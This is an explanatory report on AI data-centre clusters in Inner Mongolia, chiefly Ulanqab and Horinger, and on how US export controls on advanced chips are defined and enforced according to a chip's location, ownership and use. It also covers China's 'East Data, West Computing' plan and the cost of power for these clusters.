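# AI data-centre clusters in inner China and the enforcement of chip export controls by location

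## What the chip controls cover and who enforces them

The United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Since then, Chinese companies have built very large AI data centres in Inner Mongolia and other inland regions. One site is Ulanqab, a grassland city about four hours' drive north-west of Beijing. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) describes the city as a new frontier for computing power. A data centre there might hold chips that the American designer Nvidia sold to China lawfully, Nvidia chips that arrived in breach of US law, chips from the Chinese company Huawei, or a mix of these.

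The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sends officers to check on goods after shipment. In China, they need the Chinese government's approval for each visit and must visit within 180 days of shipment, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a law firm's summary of a congressional report. In other countries, the officers have up to five years and a good deal of discretion.

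Public claims about which chips these data centres hold are therefore thinly supported. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, and that the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the official would not say how the US government knew this. Seven months later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described a plan to fill a data centre in the same region with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The two accounts, which both rely on unnamed sources, could both be true.

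### Why Washington treats these chips as military goods

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most of that work consists of multiplications and additions. An accelerator does enormous numbers of these at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time.

Training a model means feeding it data, measuring the error in its outputs, adjusting its numerical parameters (the "weights") slightly, and repeating. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> sixteen-bit operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the scale that leading developers had reached by 2023, would take one H100 more than 300 years at full speed. Ten thousand of them could in principle finish in about twelve days. Real runs take longer, partly because the chips must keep exchanging results so that they all use the same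 weights. Developers therefore put the chips close together and join them with very fast links to form a cluster. The cluster's size limits how large a model its owner can train in a reasonable time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the Commerce Department introduced controls in 2022. The department had concluded that certain foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to monitor their own citizens. The framework also cites the risk of AI models helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) identifies the target more directly, attributing to China the goal of surpassing the military capabilities of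 the United States and its allies.

BIS bases its controls on what a cluster could do. The hardware that trains a chatbot can also train a model for signals intelligence, so BIS controls it for the whole country without requiring evidence that a particular hall in Ulanqab does military work.

China rejects the reasoning. After BIS issued a new chip rule in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law to dealings between other countries. Xinhua reported his remarks in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry made similar criticisms that day and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

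Neither ministry denied that armed forces can use the chips. Their complaint is about breadth, and US law gives it some support. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rules, says that national security requires US technological leadership, which makes it hard to distinguish protecting the country from slowing a commercial rival.

### The agency and its tools

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods and technology with both civil and military uses. They cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which pass an item to a new user or a new use within one foreign country. If a company in Shanghai lawfully imported controlled servers and then handed them to another company in Ulanqab, the transfer could need separate American permission.

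The exporter applies to BIS for this permission, called a licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend that BIS approve the application, deny it or return it without action. Disagreements go through a set escalation procedure before BIS records the decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found weaknesses in this process. Officials in the other departments said BIS had sometimes removed jointly agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

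The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long applied a "presumption of denial" to advanced chips bound for China, refusing export licences unless applicants could show good reason to grant them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review. According to Legis1, a service that follows Congress, an official had confirmed by July 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was on its way to Chinese buyers.

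BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of companies, institutions and people whom the US government reasonably believes to be acting against its security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of doing so. BIS's *China Export Control Information* gives typical grounds for listing Chinese companies: supplying military users, shipping to embargoed countries, and abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. While the chip rules cover particular types of item, a listing generally covers everything under the EAR that is supplied to the listed party, including goods that anyone else in China could buy freely. If one of two neighbouring data centres in Ulanqab were listed, an American supplier would need a licence to sell it an ordinary network switch, but not to sell the same switch to the other.

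BIS, a small agency, is responsible for all of this. GAO counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal year 2024, of which 247 were in export enforcement, to cover every controlled product and every country, including Russia. About one position in eleven was vacant. The bureau has 25 export control officers abroad and has asked Congress for money to raise the number above 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Its full request for fiscal year 2027 is $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

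The officers' main tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that an item is where it should be and that the recipient uses it as promised. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or roughly one in ten thousand, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The total includes every kind of export, and BIS picks shipments it thinks are risky, so a shipment of accelerators was presumably more likely to be selected. Even when a shipment is selected, the officer can only record the item as "unverified" if the recipient restricts access.

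Access for end-use checks has varied with Beijing's willingness to cooperate. Former BIS officials say China's Commerce Ministry long obstructed the visits. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the ministry "more forthcoming" in December 2022, but said he had seen such changes of attitude before and would wait to see whether this one lasted.

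### How US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a batch could travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in China without entering the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers such shipments with the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For advanced chips, the rule also depends on the chip's performance and, until 2025, depended on its destination. Nearly every advanced accelerator meets the technology test, because chip designers and factories almost everywhere depend on American design software and machines.

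The rule gives the United States a legal claim over these chips but does not ensure that officials know where they go. Huawei violated the controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from TSMC. American officials learned of the purchases only afterwards. When the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* appeared, they were considering fining TSMC $1 billion. Such a fine is a serious threat to a company that needs American equipment and customers, but the shell companies had much less to lose.

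By the same logic, US controls can also cover Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese processors, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risks violating US export controls and that penalties could include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. If Huawei needed a US licence to have a chip made and did not get one, the chip's users can also be in violation. The warning has little practical force against a Chinese company running Huawei chips in Ulanqab, but it matters more to firms elsewhere that might have bought them.

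### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are advanced enough to control. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of two is there because the industry counts this as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds normally include the doubling, so in practice one multiplies the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

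The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Either way, its TPP is about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster, so without it a chip's score would double or halve depending on the format tested. The regulation excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros in the data.

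The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations a second and scores 2,368. TPP measures only arithmetic, not memory or the links between chips, though both affect what a cluster can do. The links mattered a great deal in the first year of the controls.

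### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the equipment for making them. A chip fell under the rule only if it passed the 4,800 threshold for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Both could be sold legally to China until BIS withdrew the link-speed condition in October 2023. By then Chinese firms had bought an enormous number of them, according to congressional testimony by the policy analyst Gregory Allen, who could not give exact sales. Nvidia's disclosed revenue from China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion. An H800 in an Inner Mongolian data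 centre today may therefore have been bought legally, although the H100 was never legal to sell to China. The year's delay in controlling these chips is hard to square with the 2023 rule, in which BIS defended the abrupt start of the 2022 controls on the ground that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

The October 2023 rule also extended the controls to more countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Chips could still reach China through countries to which exports needed no licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to prevent this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days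 before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's reasons were the burden on industry, the resentment of countries that the rule had put in a second tier, and harm to American innovation.

BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule by press release, but the text stayed on the books for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to judge the risk themselves. Because the rule had restated the 2023 headquarters test, some doubted whether that test was still in force. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it was, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. Until then, for about a year, a seller could claim to be unsure about one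 of the central provisions. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced licensing for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. BIS kept one important piece of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

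### Where it is, whose it is, and who uses it for what

After four years of amendments to the controls, enforcers need to know where an accelerator is, who owns it, who uses it, and what it is used for before they can tell whether it is lawful.

The licence requirement depends partly on where a chip is going. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and an H100 needed a licence to be sent to Ulanqab. Under the headquarters test, any firm whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China also needs a licence for the same chip, even if the firm itself is in, say, Dubai. Use matters too, because a military purpose or the involvement of a party on the Entity List can make an otherwise permissible transaction unlawful, and because the user may be a customer working remotely from another continent.

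Each answer depends on different evidence. Someone could in principle physically observe where a chip is. Company registers and contracts record who owns it, though shell companies can obscure this. Evidence of who uses it is mostly in the operator's logs and customer accounts, and in Ulanqab the operator is a Chinese company with no duty to show them to BIS.

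## Why China builds AI clusters in Inner Mongolia and other inland regions

Data-centre companies were building in Inner Mongolia a decade before the United States restricted AI chips. The state carrier China Telecom began work in 2011 at Horinger, just south of the regional capital Hohhot, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Huawei came to Ulanqab in 2013 to discuss a cloud data centre, and Apple agreed in 2018 to build one there, according to Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (2026). The central government later included both places in a national plan, and AI then multiplied the power a data centre needs.

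### The "East Data, West Computing" plan

In 2022 eastern China had about 80% of the country's computing, while the west had about 70% of its renewable energy, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article is sceptical of the whole Eastern Data, Western Compute scheme. The scheme dates from May 2021, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, and three other agencies issued an implementation plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*.

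The agencies named eight hubs. Four are in heavily populated areas: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have fewer users but plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate. Inside the hubs, planners marked out ten zones, also called clusters, for large data centres. Inner Mongolia's zone is named after Horinger but also includes a park in Ulanqab.

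The plan divides work by how long users can wait for a reply. Data centres inside cities, with a one-way network delay of up to 10 milliseconds, handle tasks such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles. The large zones have a limit of 20 milliseconds, which is enough for video calls, telemedicine and AI inference (running a trained model). The four inland hubs were to start with jobs that don't need a quick reply, such as offline analysis and backup storage.

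That 2021 list does not include model training. By June 2024 Inner Mongolia was trying to attract it under the slogan "eastern data, western training", which appears in the regional government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a set of support measures for the Horinger zone. Training suits a distant site because the heavy, constant data traffic runs between chips inside the cluster. Developers in Beijing only have to send data and instructions, then collect the results.

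The hubs come with conditions. Inner Mongolia's government caps the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of new data centres at 1.2 and is phasing out data centres above 1.5. PUE is the electricity a whole site draws divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overhead add 20% to the computing load. The government also steers every new site of 3,000 standard racks or more into the Horinger zone by withholding support from projects elsewhere.

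New data centres in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, says officials have hardened the wording of this rule from "strive for" to "ensure". Operators can comply by connecting directly to a wind or solar farm or by buying green certificates, according to research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF, reported in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. Beijing also requires large projects to get national approval before construction starts, to try to stop speculative and duplicate building.

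Beijing also wants the data centres to use power from its wind and solar farms. Ma (2026) reports in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the previous national energy plan classed data centres as new infrastructure, while the June 2026 plan treats computing as an electrical load to connect to clean power. In July the NDRC and the National Energy Administration went further and required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

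### What Ulanqab and Horinger offer

Electricity in Ulanqab costs data centres 0.32 to 0.35 yuan (about five US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Chen Yangyuan in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. In Hohhot the price is about 0.36 yuan, according to a city promotional release cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Western Inner Mongolia has its own power grid, outside China's two main state grids, and China Economic Net's *Inside China's "Token Capital"* (2026) attributes the low prices to that independence.

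The region also has surplus power. When wind and solar output exceeds what users and transmission lines can take, grid operators turn the turbines and panels down, a practice called curtailment. Across China in 2025, wind farms lost 5.7% of their potential output to curtailment and similar losses, and solar farms lost 5.2%, according to Dagong Credit. Both figures were up from the year before. Ma finds that the largest data-centre clusters are in the regions with the highest curtailment. Ulanqab has 20.67 gigawatts of renewable capacity, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). The city's computing industry should use about 9 billion kWh in 2026, according to Xinhua, which is an average draw of roughly one gigawatt.

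The cold climate saves operators only a modest amount of money, although it gets a lot of attention in the publicity. Ulanqab's mean annual temperature is 4.3°C, and operators can cool with outside air for nearly ten months of the year. The hubs' zones average a PUE of about 1.3, according to the news site Huanqiu, and new sites in Ulanqab aim for less than 1.2. For a 100-megawatt computing load, the difference between 1.3 and 1.2 is 10 megawatts, worth about 29 million yuan a year at local prices. Data centres can also achieve a low PUE in warmer places. Huawei's data centre in Guizhou achieved 1.12 at a mean temperature of 15°C, as Huanqiu's *加快打造全国算力"一张网"* reported when the project launched in 2022.

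Land is easy to find. VNET, a company that rents out data centres, has planned a 73-hectare campus in Ulanqab, and the renewable-energy company Envision has built a single 120,000-square-metre building there.

Ulanqab is 240 to 350 kilometres from Beijing, depending on the source. A signal between them takes as little as 2.1 milliseconds each way over dedicated fibre, about a tenth of the one-way limit that the 2021 plan set for large zones. Ulanqab can therefore serve many Beijing users in real time as well as train models for them.

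### What cheap power is worth

A data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts around the clock, with a 20% overhead, uses 120 megawatts × 8,760 hours, or about 1.05 billion kWh a year. If electricity costs 0.66 yuan per kWh at an eastern site and half as much in Ulanqab, the inland site would save 0.33 yuan per kWh, or about 350 million yuan ($52 million) a year.

Alibaba Cloud's manager in Ulanqab claims a larger saving of 5 billion yuan a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Caixin Global. Such a site uses 8.8 billion kWh a year, so his figure implies that electricity is 0.57 yuan per kWh cheaper in Ulanqab and costs about 0.9 yuan per kWh elsewhere. He was presumably comparing Ulanqab with some of the most expensive alternatives.

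The chips cost far more than the electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 accelerators, sells for about $8 million and draws nearly 600 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. A 100-megawatt load can power about 167 of these systems, which would cost $1.3 billion, or about 9 billion yuan. Spread over a four-year working life, that is 2.2 billion yuan a year, and the electricity saving equals about 16% of this annual cost.

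The saving looks even smaller using a cost estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that follows data centres by satellite. It estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus costs $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts of computing. At that rate, 100 megawatts costs about 25 billion yuan, or 6.4 billion a year over four years, and cheap power saves between 5% and 6% of that yearly cost.

Irene and Nick use similar arithmetic to argue against the policy. The NDRC had argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. That is plausible, since China Mobile's AI centre in Hohhot spent about 290 million yuan on power in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses. But operating costs exclude construction and chips. With those included, electricity makes up only about 5% of the cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years, by the newsletter's estimate. The objection is weaker for a landlord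 whose tenants bring their own servers, since the landlord doesn't pay for the chips.

Idle chips are also expensive. On the two estimates above, a delay of three weeks to two months costs as much as cheap power saves in a year. A company with chips on order should therefore care more about how soon a site can supply 100 megawatts than about the price of that power.

Eastern cities struggle to offer that much power quickly. In some parts of China, getting a grid connection takes longer than building the data centre. BloombergNEF expects high prices and limits on energy consumption to hold back the Yangtze River Delta, which it otherwise ranks as the country's most competitive location. Energy quotas depend partly on government support, and in 2021 the agencies promised to help qualifying projects inside the hub zones obtain them. Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 megawatts in under twelve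 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and Alibaba says its modular data centres take 100 days to build in Ulanqab.

Alibaba's manager, however, told Chen Yangyuan that low electricity prices were the most decisive factor. Alibaba's largest base used to be in Zhangjiakou, which is nearer to Beijing and has more than 45 gigawatts of renewable capacity, according to Guo (2026), in *张家口4个算力中心项目获批绿电直连项目*. Access to power explains why a company would leave the eastern cities for either place, but price better explains why Alibaba then preferred Ulanqab to Zhangjiakou, which may be the question the manager was answering.

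### Farther from the users

Other inland regions have similar resources but have mostly grown more slowly. When Sinocities compared the zones, Zhongwei in Ningxia and Qingyang in Gansu were among the smallest, and state carriers had announced most of Zhongwei's data centres. Zhongwei now has one of the country's first solar farms to supply data centres directly. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm nearby is meant to power them at night, according to China Economic Net's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026).

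Guizhou, in the south-west, began courting data centres early, in 2013, and won Huawei, Apple and Tencent. Its natural customers are in Guangzhou, while Qingyang's are in Chengdu, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. Xinjiang and Qinghai, farther west, are not national hubs, but both have pilot projects that pair computing with clean power. Chongqing's city government plans to use a computing base in Xinjiang with clusters of at least ten thousand accelerators, under its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026).

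Network delay does not rule these places out. An NDRC spokesman said in China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) that by the end of 2025 every province could reach the eight hubs in under 20 milliseconds. Finding staff may be a bigger obstacle. A 2021 industry report that Irene and Nick cite found that 87.5% of China's data-centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country.

The two writers conclude that Chinese computing is mostly spilling over into the outskirts of rich cities. In their 2025 provincial ranking, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first and Inner Mongolia fifth. Ulanqab, less than two hours from Beijing by train, fits their argument better than it fits the slogan about the west. Inner Mongolia is also growing faster than its rank suggests. Electricity use in its hub rose by an average of 66.5% a year over the latest three years, twice the rate of Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei,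 according to *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Wang, 2026), a summary of a National Energy Administration report.

### How much is running

Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global. By October 2026, Zhang was reporting 109 projects and more than 700 billion yuan. These totals cover signed agreements, and much less is in operation.

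Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the 16-bit speed of one H100. Almost all of this capacity is in Ulanqab (about 190,000 petaflops) and Horinger (about 150,000). In May the region had about 17% of the country's AI computing, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) gives the share of AI computing projects nationwide that had started operating.

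| | In operation | Signed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, server racks | 460,000, out of 720,000 built (October 2026) | More than 7 million |
| Ulanqab, computing capacity | 190,000 petaflops (August 2026) | 1.5 million petaflops after completion of current projects |
| Inner Mongolia, investment | 7.46% of the plan (May 2026) | 731.1 billion yuan |
| China, AI computing projects | 13.6% (first nine months of 2026) | 71.6% still in planning or preparation |

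Ulanqab is unlikely to fill all 7 million racks, since that is nearly half the number running in the whole country in June 2026.

Published accounts often confuse planned capacity with operating capacity. In September, China Economic Net reported that Envision had put its Ulanqab campus into operation with a capacity of one million petaflops, but the same article gives 172,000 petaflops for the entire city. The larger figure must be the planned capacity of the campus, which could eventually hold a million accelerators and draw more than two gigawatts. Envision has not disclosed how much of the campus is running.

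BloombergNEF's forecast is more useful than the signed totals because it counts capacity in active use. More than half of China's project pipeline is in the north and north-west, and BloombergNEF expects that region to overtake the established urban areas by 2028. It still expects the region to have only about a third of national capacity in 2030.

### Empty halls and coal power

China has both empty data centres and a shortage of AI computing. Everlyn and colleagues trace this to the industry's history of building for many small customers. AI servers need far more power per cabinet, so an older hall with free racks may be useless for them. Location and equipment also matter. Irene and Nick cite a Chinese state newspaper's account of a centre 20 kilometres outside a western city, where less than half of the rack space was in use and the servers ran at under 30% of capacity.

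Ulanqab's 260,000 built but inactive racks could be a sign of the same trouble. But the city is growing fast, so the racks could also simply be new, and export controls limit the supply of chips to put in them.

*Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble to build, in which the small coastal town of Shatian announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island. Forecasts differ on whether there will be enough demand. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, according to China National Radio's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026), while BloombergNEF expects 329 billion. Chinese data centres used about 170 billion kWh in 2025, so both forecasts imply rapid growth, but under the lower one many planned halls would not be needed.

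Centrin Data, an operator in Ulanqab, has 300 megawatts of its own wind and solar capacity, a dedicated 16-kilometre line and a large battery, but these replace 38.74% of the electricity it would otherwise buy. The rest comes from the public grid. Inner Mongolia is a major coal-producing region, so some of that grid power comes from coal.

Operators can still report much higher shares. Alibaba claims 90% green power in Ulanqab, and UCloud, another cloud company, claims about 80% there. Since 2025, certificates have been the only official proof of renewable use, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres. A certificate shows that a wind or solar farm generated a given amount of electricity, but a data centre that holds one may still run on coal power on a windless night. Direct lines avoid most of this ambiguity, but local authorities had approved only twelve such projects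 for computing nationwide by the end of September 2026.

New wind and solar farms will help, though perhaps less than officials suggest. A Ulanqab official told Xinhua that the land around the city's zero-carbon industrial park could yield another 30 billion kWh a year, enough to cover future growth in demand. At two gigawatts, Envision's campus alone would use 17.5 billion kWh a year, more than half of that.

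### Whether the clusters are inland to hide chips

Some facts raise the suspicion that Chinese companies build in Inner Mongolia to hide restricted chips. Envision has not named the accelerators it is installing. The American official who accused DeepSeek of training on banned Blackwell chips thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The region also has many large data halls that could house smuggled chips.

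Chip export controls probably don't explain the choice of these regions. China Telecom, Huawei and Apple chose them between 2011 and 2018, and the government published its plan in May 2021, well over a year before the first controls.

Distance from Beijing would not hide much anyway. American officers need China's permission to inspect a data centre in either Shanghai or Ulanqab, and walls hide the servers equally well in both cities. A large new campus on open grassland is, if anything, easier to notice. Epoch AI has used satellite images to count the chillers on one of VNET's buildings. Bloomberg and Chinese state media have sent reporters to the construction sites, and Ulanqab advertises its tenants by naming boulevards after them. Someone who mainly wanted secrecy would do better to spread the chips among ordinary data centres in the east.

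The pattern of growth also fits the economic explanation better. The fastest growth is in Ulanqab, which has cheap, plentiful power and is a short train ride from Beijing. If companies wanted remoteness for its own sake, Qinghai and Xinjiang should be growing faster than Ulanqab. Some owners may still have put restricted chips there, but they would have had reason to choose the site anyway.

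## Deciding whether a chip in a given place and in given hands is lawful

An accelerator's history matters as much as its present address. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to events: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. To decide whether a chip in Ulanqab is lawful, an investigator has to go through each of these events and ask the same questions, under the rules in force on that date:

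1. How do the regulations classify the chip?
2. Which country was it going to?
3. Where are the headquarters of the company that received it, and of that company's ultimate parent?
4. Was anyone involved on a restricted-party list?
5. What did the recipient intend to do with it?
6. If the exporter needed a licence, did BIS grant one, or did an exception apply?

A single factor, such as the chip's location, can be enough to require a licence. A Japanese company with no Chinese owner still needs one to put an H100 in Shanghai.

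### Classifying the chip

Every product on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some AI servers are classified under other numbers, with the suffix ".z" added, because of another feature such as encryption. The chip controls still apply to them. Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to put these classifications on the commercial invoice so that companies abroad can recognise a controlled item when they receive one.

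The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of 5.92 or more. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced circuitry. Without this second measure, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell them as a set.

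A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker chips. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside both tiers, with a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9. In April 2025 the US government nevertheless told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without changing the published rules.

### Where location decides and where ownership does

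For a chip going to China, location alone creates the licence requirement. Every 3A090 chip bound for Ulanqab needs a licence, even if an American cloud company will own and run it.

The 2022 controls applied to chips sent to China and Macau, so a Chinese cloud company could lawfully fill a data centre in Singapore with H100s and train its models there. BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, citing concern about Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries". Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

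BIS chose to test where a company is headquartered rather than where it is registered, which matters because Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands but run from China. "Headquarters" is a vague term, however. When BIS introduced the test, it asked the public how to define the term and whether exporters could get the information they needed to apply the test. For example, a company whose Chinese founders have moved its management to Singapore is much harder to classify than Alibaba.

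For chips made abroad, including Nvidia's, the test applies if such a company is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. Selling to a Chinese company through a Malaysian buyer therefore doesn't change whether the sale is lawful, though it may well keep the seller from learning that the Chinese company is involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the test in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It added that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips because of the guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes this as a limited, temporary reprieve and notes that BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. The reprieve allows operators to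 keep running the machines but does not excuse a seller who shipped them without a licence.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent are in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files reports. The rule also restored licence requirements for other countries that the US government groups together over security or missile concerns, according to Morrison Foerster.

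A Blackwell server going to Malaysia needs only a report if an American company will own it, but a licence if a Malaysian company will. If a Chinese subsidiary will own it, it needs a licence that BIS would refuse by default. In Japan, only the Chinese subsidiary would need a licence, as long as the data centre was not going to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.

Within China, a chip's location has little legal significance. A company that moves its own licensed servers from Shanghai to Ulanqab has not made an in-country transfer, because neither the user nor the use has changed, although its licence might separately tie the servers to a site. If it sells them to a neighbouring firm in Shanghai, it has made an in-country transfer and needs a new licence.

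### Listed parties and the companies they own

An accelerator bound for China needs a licence whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List, so a listing mainly affects how officials judge the application.

Large Chinese groups often run data centres through subsidiaries, so it matters whether a parent's listing also covers its subsidiaries. BIS had long treated legally distinct subsidiaries of listed companies as unlisted. Its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* explains that listed parties' stakes are added together. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of an operator in Ulanqab, their combined 55% would subject it to the same restrictions as its owners. If the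 owners' restrictions differed, the strictest would apply.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, after an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The suspension covers affiliates in every country, not only China. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. Until then, the "legally distinct" standard applies, so restrictions generally cover only the listed parties themselves, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

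The two ownership tests can therefore classify the same company differently. A Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm currently counts as Chinese when it orders an accelerator, but does not count as listed when it orders a network switch.

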